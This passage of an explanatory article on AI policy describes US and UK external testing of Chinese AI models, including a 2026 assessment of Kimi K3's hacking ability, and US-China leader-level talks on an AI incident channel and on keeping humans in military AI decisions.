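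China is the harder case and mattered most to Brockman's argument about an adversarial race, but it was not among the network's founding members. American and British testers measure Chinese models from the outside. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it was behind the leading American closed models at hacking. That finding is most obviously useful to Washington for judging who is ahead.

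The two governments started talking at the presidential level in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither side put the agreement in a written statement.

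Nothing in these accounts suggests that measurement teams brought the two sides together. The attack on Hugging Face, two months before the September summit, had shown more vividly than any benchmark why governments might need a channel for reporting incidents. But the channel may eventually need the people Brockman had in mind, because governments have to agree on what counts as an incident before one can report it to another. Congress has not yet settled that question for American companies.
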